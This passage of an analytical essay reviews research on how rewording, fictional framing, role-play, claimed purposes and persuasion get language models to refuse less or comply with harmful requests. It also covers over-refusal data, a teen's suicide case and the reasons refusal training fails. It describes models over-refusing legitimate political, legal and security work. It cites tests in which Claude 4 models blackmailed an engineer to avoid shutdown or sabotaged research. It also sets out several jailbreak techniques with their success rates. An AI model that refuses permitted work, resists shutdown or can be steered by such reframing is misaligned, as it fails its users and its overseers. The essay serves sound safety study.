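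A single edit can both replace a word and remove a cue. Suppose the juror request reads, "As a juror, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly George's statement points to William." Changing "juror" to "participant" removes the only sign of a trial, so the new version could come from a police training exercise or a party game. If the request instead begins "You are a juror in William's robbery trial", the same edit is only a substitution, because the request still mentions the trial. A researcher can check whether an edit removed a cue by showing the new wording to someone who hasn't seen the old one and asking what situation it describes.

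In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench prompts that eight open models, most of them small, tended to refuse. They replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm, and each model answered each version ten times. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced an unimportant word instead, the refusal rate changed by at most 2 points, so the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

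In the 57 prompts where the cue was a phrase, such as "without getting caught", the researchers deleted it. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, though the drop in the one Llama model could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that deletion changes the request. The phrase was evidence about the asker's purpose, so part of the larger drop may be a reasonable response to a different question.

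A user guessing at synonyms would probably do worse than these figures suggest, since the researchers chose which word to replace by examining the model's internal activity. When they instead added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had been answering, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. A model's score on a list of test prompts therefore depends partly on the list's vocabulary. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests this may be because models learn to refuse whatever resembles the harmful examples in their training.

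### One rewrite of 695 harmful requests

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts how often models answer harmful requests before and after rewording, which the juror study does not. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells training data to AI developers, and they mainly criticize the lists of requests used to test models. They argue that two of these lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain so many phrases like "steal confidential information" that a model can score well by reacting to the phrases alone. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school math problems.

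After dropping near-duplicates and overlaps, they had 695 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to rewrite each request without its triggering cues but keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details. They sent both versions to ten models and counted a reply to a rewritten request as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical enough to use in the real world.

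| List | Requests | Attack success, original wording: mean (range across models) | Attack success, after one rewrite: mean (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% (0–17.87%) | 87.54% (79.71–95.65%) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% (0.50–36.00%) | 79.10% (70.50–89.00%) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% (0–20.49%) | 88.06% (73.96–96.53%) |

GPT-4o, for example, gave no harmful answers to the original AdvBench requests and harmful answers to 81% of the rewritten ones. Luck can't produce a change of that size over hundreds of requests. A reply to an original request had only to be unsafe to count as harmful, while a reply to a rewritten request also had to be practical. This extra requirement lowered the AdvBench average only slightly, from 88.16% to 87.54%.

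### Can the judge be trusted?

GPT-5.1 also judged the replies, in separate calls. If the model lost part of a request's harmful aim while rewriting it, it might overlook the same loss while judging. As a check, three human experts rated 100 randomly chosen replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of the experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while the experts agreed with one another 82% and 77% of the time on average. Golchin and Wetter conclude that GPT-5.1 is a reliable substitute for the human judges.

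The comparison favors the judge, because a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote. Suppose each expert independently gives the right safety label 90% of the time. Two experts would then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which matches the figure in the appendix. The majority of three would be right about 97% of the time, and a fourth such expert would agree with it about 88% of the time. GPT-5.1 did about as well on safety as this fourth expert would have.

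Most of the replies also had the same label. If 85 of the 100 were unsafe, a judge that labeled every reply unsafe would agree with the experts 85% of the time. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.1 recognizes harmless replies, and mistaking harmless replies for unsafe ones would inflate the results.

Still, judging errors can't explain most of the rise. Assuming the 100 replies are typical, the success rates would drop by at most 16 points even if GPT-5.1 had erred in favor of success in every disagreement on both questions. All three averages would stay above 60%.

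The experts checked only the replies. It is harder to know whether each rewritten request kept its original aim, because the main safeguard is an instruction telling the judge to rate a reply as safer if it doesn't serve that aim.

### Two changes at once

A more serious problem is that every rewrite combines two changes. GPT-5.1 replaced charged words with neutral ones, and it also moved real people, institutions and settings into an invented world, such as a game. Golchin and Wetter always apply the two together, and none of their results separate them. To separate them for the juror task, a researcher would need all four of these versions:

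| | Real setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Original word** | You are a juror in William's trial. | In a game, Ana is a juror in William's trial. |
| **Neutral word** | You are a participant in William's trial. | In a game, Ana is a participant in William's trial. |

*Intent Laundering* compares the equivalents of the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both the word and the setting. If a model refuses the first and answers the second, the cause may be the new word, the game, or both together. Golchin and Wetter attribute the whole effect to removing cues. An invented setting does remove some cues, such as the name of a real minority group, but it also turns the request into fiction, which may affect the model in other ways.

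The invented setting also makes it harder to say that the request is still the same. The effects standard depends on what an answer lets a person do, and here the reader first has to translate the answer back to the real world. GPT-5.1 judged that almost all of the unsafe replies would still apply in the real world. The human experts agreed with each other on practicality only 77% of the time, so they evidently found this difficult to judge.

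Other evidence suggests that refusals depend less on trigger words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares AdvBench requests that contain trigger words with others that don't. It reports that one model refused 100% of both kinds, while another refused 66% of those with trigger words and 59% of those without. However, the two groups contain different requests, not rewordings of the same ones. A request without trigger words can also state a harmful aim plainly, with a phrase such as "without getting caught". This result is compatible with Golchin and Wetter's if models recognize a plainly stated harmful aim in many different wordings but often miss one that is only implied. Golchin and Wetter told GPT-5.1 to make the harmful aim implicit, which is a much bigger change than replacing a keyword.

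Zhang and colleagues found that well-chosen synonyms made the eight models they tested more likely to answer harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. But most of those models are small, and neither study shows that a single synonym would get most harmful requests past a leading commercial model.

The models in *Intent Laundering* are also getting old. Nine of the ten tested on AdvBench and HarmBench date from 2024 or 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. For several of them, Golchin and Wetter also turned off or set low the models' reasoning, which is the step-by-step working a model does before it replies. They considered reasoning unnecessary for the task, but it may have affected refusals a good deal.

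### Cisco's tests of newer models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the technology company Cisco, provides some evidence on reasoning. It tested 15 commercial models from five developers. In single-turn tests, the attacker sent one prompt and got one reply. In multi-turn tests, the attacker could adapt over a conversation, for example by reframing a request after a refusal, which is closer to how a person rewords a refused request. The table shows selected results.

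| Model | Attack success, single-turn | Attack success, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Turning on reasoning halved Grok's failures in the longer conversations. If reasoning helps other models as much, Golchin and Wetter's figures overstate how easily users could get past the same models with reasoning on, but Grok's result alone is weak evidence that it does.

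Amazon's three Nova models did much better in conversations than on single prompts, although conversations give the attacker extra chances. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the gap between the columns isn't due to persistence alone.

Conley and Chang also report that a technique they call "soft paraphrase" succeeded 29.21% of the time with a single prompt across all 15 models, the second-highest rate of any technique. This rate isn't comparable to the 79 to 88% in *Intent Laundering*. There is no matching figure for the same requests before paraphrasing, so it's unclear how much the paraphrase added. The 29.21% is also an average over very different models. The Claude models failed on fewer than 4% of all single prompts, while Nova Micro failed on most.

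Cisco's percentages call for caution. Its researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rate, which pushes the numbers up. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, and for this report they didn't recheck the labels that marked each attack as a success or failure. Cisco also sells AI security. In announcing the results, it argues that protection has to move "outside the model" and writes that the findings are meant to inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. The rankings within each test are more trustworthy than the percentages, because every model faced the same prompts.

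Gemini 3 Pro is the only model in both studies. It complied with 18% of Cisco's single prompts and 79% to 86% of Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests, depending on the list. A purpose-made rewrite therefore seems much more effective against it than the average prompt in Cisco's collection, even though Cisco favored prompts that worked.

The contrast is even greater for Claude, but the two studies tested different Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 answered 70 to 80% of the rewritten requests, while the five newer Claude models in Cisco's test failed on 2 to 4% of single prompts. Anthropic may have made the newer models more resistant to rewording in general, or may have trained them against the kinds of attack in Cisco's collection. Sending Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests to the newer models would help show which. Neither study includes Anthropic's Fable models or OpenAI's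 Astra.

### Names of places and leaders

The name of a country or its ruler can trigger a refusal, as words for harmful acts can, even when the request is for ordinary political speech.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that rules on what content Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. In March 2026, researchers for the study asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems criticizing governments and leaders. They kept the wording of each request the same except for the target. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, where people can criticize the government freely, and 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against such criticism.

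The researchers sent each request five times. They switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so the refusals should come from the models. An automated classifier sorted all 13,524 replies in the study, including those to other types of question, and matched human reviewers' labels 97% of the time. It counted a poem with no criticism as a refusal, which seems fair because the user had asked for criticism.

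The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or poems, and GPT-5.2 refused about the same share for both groups of countries (23% and 24%). Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer group and 59% for the other, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. A developer can evidently build a capable model whose refusals don't depend on these names.

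The type of request also mattered. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They refused over 90% of requests that involved violence against the authorities, again with little difference between the groups. The name of a country seems to matter most when a model is neither very willing nor very unwilling to do the task.

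Unlike in the other tests, changing the name here changes the request. A flyer against the king of Thailand can't serve the same purpose as one against the king of the UK, so by the effects standard they are different requests, and a model might have a reason to treat them differently. Someone who hands out the first flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. The models refused flyers more often than poems, which is consistent with a concern about protests, and some mentioned the user's safety. But the prompts were in English and didn't say that the user was in Thailand, and a model could have written the flyer and warned the user about the risk. The Oversight Board regards the requests as legitimate political expression, so in its view the refusals are over-refusals.

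The models may be reacting to names that often appear in texts about political conflict, rather than to the laws themselves. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the five restrictive ones. The study can't establish the cause, as the Oversight Board acknowledges, because each group has only five places and the places differ in many ways besides their laws.

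The models' own explanations for refusing don't help much. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once on the grounds that it couldn't criticize "any other political leader" for a protest, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. This inconsistency is also relevant to the juror study, in which Harrington and Stillwell relied largely on the models' explanations to conclude that the models were avoiding legal advice.

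### The identity of the user

A cue can also come from what users say about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, began each conversation with a short introduction from an invented user, then made a sensitive request. They tested GPT-3.5, the free ChatGPT model at the time, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

GPT-3.5 refused to help argue for conservative positions 44% of the time when the user introduced themselves as a conservative and 76% of the time when they introduced themselves as a liberal. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. Neither the effects standard nor the evidence standard justifies the difference, because the requested argument was the same whoever asked for it, and a person's politics are poor evidence that they plan to misuse it. A liberal who wanted to understand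 the case against gun control could have got more help by pretending to be a conservative. The model also tended to treat fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives, although the correlation was moderate (0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The model also refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often when the invented user was a woman, a younger person or Asian-American. The evidence for this is weaker than for the political results. ChatGPT wrote five introductions for each identity, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, the refusal rates for these requests differed significantly. Some of the apparent effect of gender or ethnicity may therefore come from other details in the introductions. For political requests, two sets with the same identity gave similar results.

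All the percentages are also higher and more variable than a typical user would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. That is a sensible way to detect a small influence, but the results are a poor guide to how often it matters.

### The identity the model is asked to adopt

In the juror task, the personal details describe someone the model has to imitate. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of prompt in 16 small and medium-sized open models. They asked the models how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would classify a text, using 15 identities and nine phrasings of the question. All the tasks were harmless, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

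The choice of model affected refusal rates the most, followed by the task, the identity the model was asked to imitate, and the phrasing. The models refused 14.68% of the time on average when rating how offensive a text was, but only 1.37% when deciding whether one sentence followed logically from another. Across the tasks, they refused most often when imitating a Black person (14.67%) or a White person (12.34%), so mentioning race at all seems to have prompted refusals. They refused least often when imitating an able-bodied person (4.24%).

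For some models, the identity caused almost all the refusals. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness questions when the prompt included an identity and almost none when it didn't. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% with an identity but also about 75% without one, so the task itself caused most of its refusals.

Newer versions of Llama and Qwen hardly refused at all. Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10% of the offensiveness questions, and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. But Google's second-generation Gemma models refused more often than the first generation. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of a reply, so they probably missed some, but they are unlikely to have missed enough to reverse such large differences.

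The nine phrasings didn't replace or remove a sensitive word, so the low rank of phrasing is little evidence against the brittleness of refusals. The phrasings differed in ways that had little to do with harm, such as "classify" or "label", and in how strictly they required the model to pick an answer. The result fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced unimportant words: rewording does little unless it changes a cue.

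It also suggests another explanation for the refusals in the juror study. In the early runs, Harrington and Stillwell asked for jurors who varied in ethnicity, sex, politics and income. A model might have refused to guess how a person's ethnicity affects their view of a suspect, whatever reason it gave. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the courtroom setting and removing the personal details, then doing the reverse.

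## Fictional frames, role-play and claimed purposes

Harrington and Stillwell also got past refusals by presenting the juror task as fiction. A user can present a request as fiction by asking for a story that contains the material or by giving the model a role to play. People often group these with a third frame, in which the user claims a purpose or authority for asking. Stories and roles are openly invented, but a claimed purpose is a statement about the real world that may be true or false.

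| Frame | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| None | From 0 to 10, how strongly would George's statement push a juror toward finding William guilty? |
| Story | Write a short scene in which Ana, a juror in William's trial, rates George's statement from 0 to 10. |
| Assigned role | You are a juror in William's trial. Rate George's statement from 0 to 10. |
| Claimed purpose | I study juries at a law school. From 0 to 10, how would a juror in William's trial rate George's statement? |

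Of these frames, only the story worked in the juror study. Some models refused when Harrington and Stillwell asked them to rate the evidence "as if you were a juror", and Claude refused in most runs even when told, truthfully, that the request was for academic research.

Attackers usually combine these frames. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four role-play prompts based on earlier attacks. Each contains a persona, a scenario, rules and other parts, so comparing a prompt with the bare request can't separate the effects of those parts.

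The distinction between fictional framing and role-play can also matter for defenses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defense that strengthens a model's internal signal for refusal. It cut the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5% but was less effective against role-play. The model would start to refuse, but the persona would then shift the rest of the reply back toward the harmful answer.

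### Why fiction is hard to police

Crime novels and thrillers depict murders and break-ins, but a story can also contain instructions that work just as well in real life. Developers therefore can't reasonably forbid everything labeled as fiction, or safely allow all of it.

Safety training can make a model less helpful with harmless requests. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer, gives an example from a small Llama model. Before training with this method, the model answered a question about getting away with murder in a mystery novel with a useful list of plot devices, such as false clues and an unreliable narrator. Afterward, it offered vague advice about emotional resonance and responsible storytelling. The paper attributes the change to the word "murder", although the question mentioned a novel.

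Judging a story by where it might lead causes a similar problem. In an example from *SafeBehavior* (2025), a defense that checks requests in stages first rated a story about a hacker in a surveillance state as borderline, then rejected it as harmful with 96% confidence. The evidence it listed was that the hacker was preparing an operation and wanted to expose secrets, which are plot points rather than techniques. The concern was that the story could lead to planning a real intrusion "if made concrete", which is true of almost any thriller about hacking.

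Partial help is often a better answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a sample reply that gives advice on writing a thriller but tells the writer to leave out explicit harmful guidance and focus on the characters and the consequences. Most novelists would lose little by this, because few readers check the technical details, but it would be a real loss for some writers who care about technical accuracy.

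### Taking the story away

One way to apply the effects standard to a reply is to remove the characters, setting and dialogue and ask what a reader could do with the rest. If the rest is an answer that the model should have refused to give directly, the story bypassed the refusal.

Suppose the model writes a scene in which Ana fidgets, remembers her brother's arrest and finally writes down a 7. With the scene removed, the researcher still has the 7 they wanted. That answer is useful outside the story, but it is harmless, so the model has done nothing wrong. Removing the fiction shows whether it made any difference to what the user received, but someone still has to decide whether the user should have received it.

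The fictional frame may also make the 7 less accurate than a direct answer would have been. Even without a story, the models in Harrington and Stillwell's study invented jurors who seemed to belong in a television drama, "skewed more by narrative logic than by statistical realism". A model writing about Ana might likewise choose a 7 because it suits the scene.

The test works best on instructions. It is harder to apply to writing that does harm by being read, such as a scam letter or a demagogue's speech. A novelist may need the letter, but a real scammer could copy it and send it. Removing the story leaves the letter intact, so applying the test strictly would mean forbidding a good deal of ordinary fiction. It seems more sensible to ask how useful the letter would be to a real scammer. A plea to an invented aunt is much less useful than a convincing imitation of a message from a named bank.

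Scenes that are harmless on their own can also add up to a harmful answer if each contains one step of a procedure. An evaluator who reads each reply separately would judge them all harmless. Invented stand-ins for real things, like those in Golchin and Wetter's rewrites, are also hard to judge.

Finally, the same detail can be safe for most readers and dangerous for one. A chatbot that repeats a fact found in many published novels adds little to what the public knows, but the fact may still harm a person in crisis. No one can tell from the text alone whether such a reply is safe.

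### How much roles change refusals

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) compared seven framings of a mildly harmful request, which was to answer a claim with a fallacy such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The 80 claims ranged from Argentina's victory in the 2022 World Cup to the flatness of the Earth. Kanke sent four models 15 versions of the request for each claim, five times each, and obtained 23,990 valid replies. The table shows how often the models refused under four of the framings.

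| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model is a debate coach with students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User says they want to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, the debate-coach role nearly eliminated refusals, while the campaign and the stated wish to manipulate made them much more common. The subject of the claim mattered far less. Averaged over all models and prompts, the refusal rate for each claim was between 19.3% and 30.3%.

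Some of this sensitivity is reasonable under the evidence standard, because a model should be warier of a user who admits to wanting to manipulate people. Oddly, though, Claude refused the political campaigner more often than the admitted manipulator. DeepSeek and Grok refused so rarely that the coach role had almost no refusals to reduce.

The role also changed the answers. Under the coach framing, 89 to 99% of replies, depending on the model, named the fallacy they used. A user could still delete the label and use the argument outside the classroom. But debate students need examples of bad arguments, and one more bad argument does little damage. A tester who counted only refusals would not distinguish a labeled example from ready-made propaganda.

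Kanke's coach framing combines a role with an educational purpose, so its effect can't be credited to the role alone. Kanke acknowledges that the framings differ in several ways at once. Two AI judges agreed on 98.9% of the refusal labels, but no human checked them.

With more harmful requests, the effect of a role varied greatly between models. *PersonaHate* (2026) asked three older models to write hateful text for research on hate speech, both directly and through invented personas. It used 100 personas and 34 target groups, or 3,400 prompts per model for each method. With personas, refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku. Refusals were detected by searching for stock phrases, so replies not counted as refusals weren't necessarily hateful.

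A role can also cause over-refusal. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than ordinary models to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. The extra compliance faded over the conversation to roughly the level of models without a persona. The over-refusal didn't fade in the same way, and it got worse in conversations centered on the persona. A single-message test would therefore overstate how long a role weakens refusals.

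Researchers can also test a fictional frame by removing it. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which studied how models behave in simulated crimes, included an experiment on the effect of telling models that a user was carrying out the plans in the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 4.5% of the time without that claim and 73.2% of the time when given a strong version of it along with a claim about responsibility. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 91.8% of the time even without these claims. The six models from other developers never refused.

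When asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim that the crimes were real as credible, but it refused far more often when given the claim. DeepSeek-R1 rated the strong version of the claim credible over 94% of the time and still never refused. DeepSeek's behavior is harder to defend than Claude's, which makes sense if even a small chance of real harm is a good enough reason to refuse.

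### Claimed purposes and newer systems

Whether a claimed purpose is true doesn't predict whether the claim will work. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), researchers who wanted toxic comments for testing safety classifiers told the models that the request was for academic research, and refusals fell by an average of 30.59 percentage points. A similar claim rarely worked on Claude in the juror study, although the subject was far more innocent.

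Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested claimed purposes on some of the newest systems. For each of 50 tasks involving flaws in real or practice software, they asked a model, in three separate requests, to analyze the code, demonstrate the flaw and write a working attack. They counted all analysis requests as safe and all attack requests as risky, and sorted the demonstrations by how much they would help an attacker. They then repeated the requests with each of four claimed purposes: coursework, defending a company's systems, testing a client's security and measuring what AI can do.

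GPT-5.6 Terra was the only system that became easier to misuse when users stated a purpose. It correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without a stated purpose and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request regardless of the stated purpose, but it became less helpful with safe requests, answering 53.4% without a stated purpose and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. Campbell and colleagues found a similar effect in older models when student defenders mentioned that they had permission.

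The claimed purposes had little effect on refusals by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but for different reasons. DeepSeek refused only five of the 1,290 requests in the main test, so there were almost no refusals to reduce. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request for a demonstration or an attack, including 157 demonstrations that the researchers considered safe.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 resist claimed purposes, which is an improvement over GPT-5.6 Terra. But they seem to do so by refusing almost everything beyond code analysis, so a true purpose doesn't help either. This resistance may not come from the models' own training, since the companies' filters and automatic switches to other models produced 99.5% of the commercial systems' refusals in the main test.

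*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey of 95 people in which 66.3% said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The survey is small and relies on people's own judgment of what was legitimate, so it can't show how often models refuse legitimate requests.

### The Wharton persuasion studies

A user can also put social pressure on a model. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who popularized the principles, was one of the researchers.

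One study tested the effect of persuasion on two requests over 28,000 conversations. In one request, the user asked the model to call them a jerk. To test an appeal to authority, the user added that somebody had promised the model would help. The model complied 32% of the time when that person had no knowledge of AI, and 72% of the time when it was Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer. Over all the conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

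Asking for an insult is a good experiment but a poor example of danger, because a user who requests one isn't harmed by getting it. The persuasion therefore mostly corrected an over-refusal, but it still shows that the model's answer depended on a claim that it couldn't check and that had little bearing on whether the insult was harmful.

Wharton now labels that study preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a larger study of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The researchers dropped the insult and asked only for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles, they compared a persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle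 and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The effect wasn't limited to one company's models. An AI judge sorted responses into refusals, partial answers that withheld key details, and full answers, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73).

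The 16-point rise is less than half the 39-point rise in the first study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the first study's use of a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request. The second explanation is only partly right, because the 2025 study also asked for instructions for making a drug, as GeekWire reported. Reasoning may well have helped, and the models' written reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion. But researchers would have to test the same model with reasoning on and off to measure how much it helped, because the models, requests and prompts all changed between the studies.

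The most effective principle in the 2026 study was commitment, which is not a frame. The user first gets help with an easier request and then asks for more. Commitment raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while the other six principles raised it by about 12 percentage points on average. Authority, the principle closest to a claimed purpose, raised it from 25% to 35%. Some control prompts already gave the model a role in a short scene, so in those cases the study measured what persuasion added to role-play, not the effect of the role itself.

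The percentages don't show how often these models help with drug requests in general, because the researchers used a pilot test to choose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This excludes the cases where refusals are firmest.

### The fictional purpose in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a real conversation in which a user claimed a fictional purpose. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued the company that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods.

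According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT itself raised the possibility of a fictional purpose by offering to help if Adam was asking as a writer. It allegedly added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked for more, it allegedly resisted at first and gave him crisis resources, but answered the question after he said he was building a character. The parents argue that ChatGPT had taught him how to get around its safeguards, and that his earlier messages had made it clear he was suicidal.

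In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also argued that he had bypassed the safeguards, partly by claiming to be building a character, as Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted by Carrier Management (2025).

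Both sides say that Adam mentioned a character, but they disagree about who is responsible for what followed. As the complaint describes the exchange, he gave a fictional purpose for a factual question rather than asking for a story, and the answer would have been just as usable without the character. If the parents' account is accurate, the earlier conversation also gave ChatGPT strong evidence that the purpose was false, so the mention of a character should have made no difference to the answer under either the effects standard or the evidence standard.

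## Why refusals follow wording

Harrington and Stillwell call the guardrails they encountered superficial. They may mean only that people can get past a refusal with little effort, which depends on the people as well as the model. But "superficial" could also mean any of three things about the model itself, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
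|---|---|---|
| Refusal is cue-dependent | Surface features of the prompt decide whether the model refuses | Several tries of the same request in matched wordings |
| Refusal is front-loaded | Safety training mainly changed the first words of the reply | A word-by-word comparison of models with and without the training |
| Refusal is detachable | A small part of the model produces refusals, and altering it leaves the model's knowledge intact | A change inside the model, then a test of what it still knows |

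Rewording can establish only cue-dependence, and only if the changed words carried no real information about the request or the person asking. It is not evidence of front-loading, because a model that stayed cautious throughout its replies could still misread a reworded prompt. It provides half the evidence for detachability, because an answer after rewording proves that the model already had the knowledge, but not that a small part of the model was holding it back. *PrisonBreak*, the attack on a model's weights that Harrington and Stillwell cite, is evidence for detachability.

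### How training can teach a shortcut

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses some example requests and answers others. Any feature that separates the two groups helps the model do this, even if the feature has little to do with harm.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. A charged word such as "steal" appears in 480 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. A model that refused whenever a request contained such a word would be right about 480 harmful requests and 490 harmless ones, or 97% of the total. It would have to learn more about harm only to get the other 30 right.

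The rule of refusing requests that contain charged words does much worse with real users, causing both bypasses and over-refusals. If only 50 of their 500 harmful requests contain a charged word, the model answers the other 450. If 100 of their 500 harmless requests come from programmers asking how to kill a process, it refuses all 100.

Real models learn something subtler than a list of words. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, replacing words with neutral synonyms prevented only some of the refusals, so the words were part of the decision but usually not all of it. The juror refusals could have a similar origin. A developer who wants a model to decline legal advice would probably train it on requests with many words like "trial" and "guilty", which the juror task also contains. Without the training examples, this explanation is a guess.

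Irrelevant words can affect other safety behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI system that could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a random name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The researchers think safety training had tied good behavior to a character called Claude, so the model partly lost that behavior when given another name.

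### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, and researchers still use both.

One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose the juror request ends with "Reply with a single number from 0 to 10." A refusal would break that instruction, so training to follow instructions pushes the model toward an answer. Placing the request in a courtroom story can have a similar effect, because an apology from an AI system would be an unlikely next line. Rewording a prompt can change which part of the training has more influence, and therefore whether the model refuses.

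The other explanation is mismatched generalization, in which a model's safety training covers fewer kinds of input than its abilities do. The model learned language from a huge range of text but learned to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. If those examples were all in English, the model might refuse the juror question in English and answer it in Welsh. Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger wouldn't solve this, because they would also understand more kinds of request that their safety training never covered.

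Anthropic later found a gap like this in its own training. In tests with invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was that safety training hadn't covered such situations. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They believe that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from predicting text, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue AI.

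One experiment supports the coverage explanation quite directly. Researchers took training conversations with harmful requests, left the user's words unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Training on this mixture reduced misbehavior in the tests faster than training on the plain conversations did. The effect was small, but the requests had not changed.

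The two explanations call for different remedies. More varied examples should help with a gap in coverage, but they won't establish which goal takes priority when two conflict. The success of a rewording doesn't show which problem was responsible. Replacing "juror" with "participant" creates no obvious conflict between goals, so a gap in coverage seems the more likely cause. The fictional version of the task could involve either problem or both.

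### The first words of a reply

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. If a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model with no safety training will probably go on to decline, because that is how such sentences usually continue.

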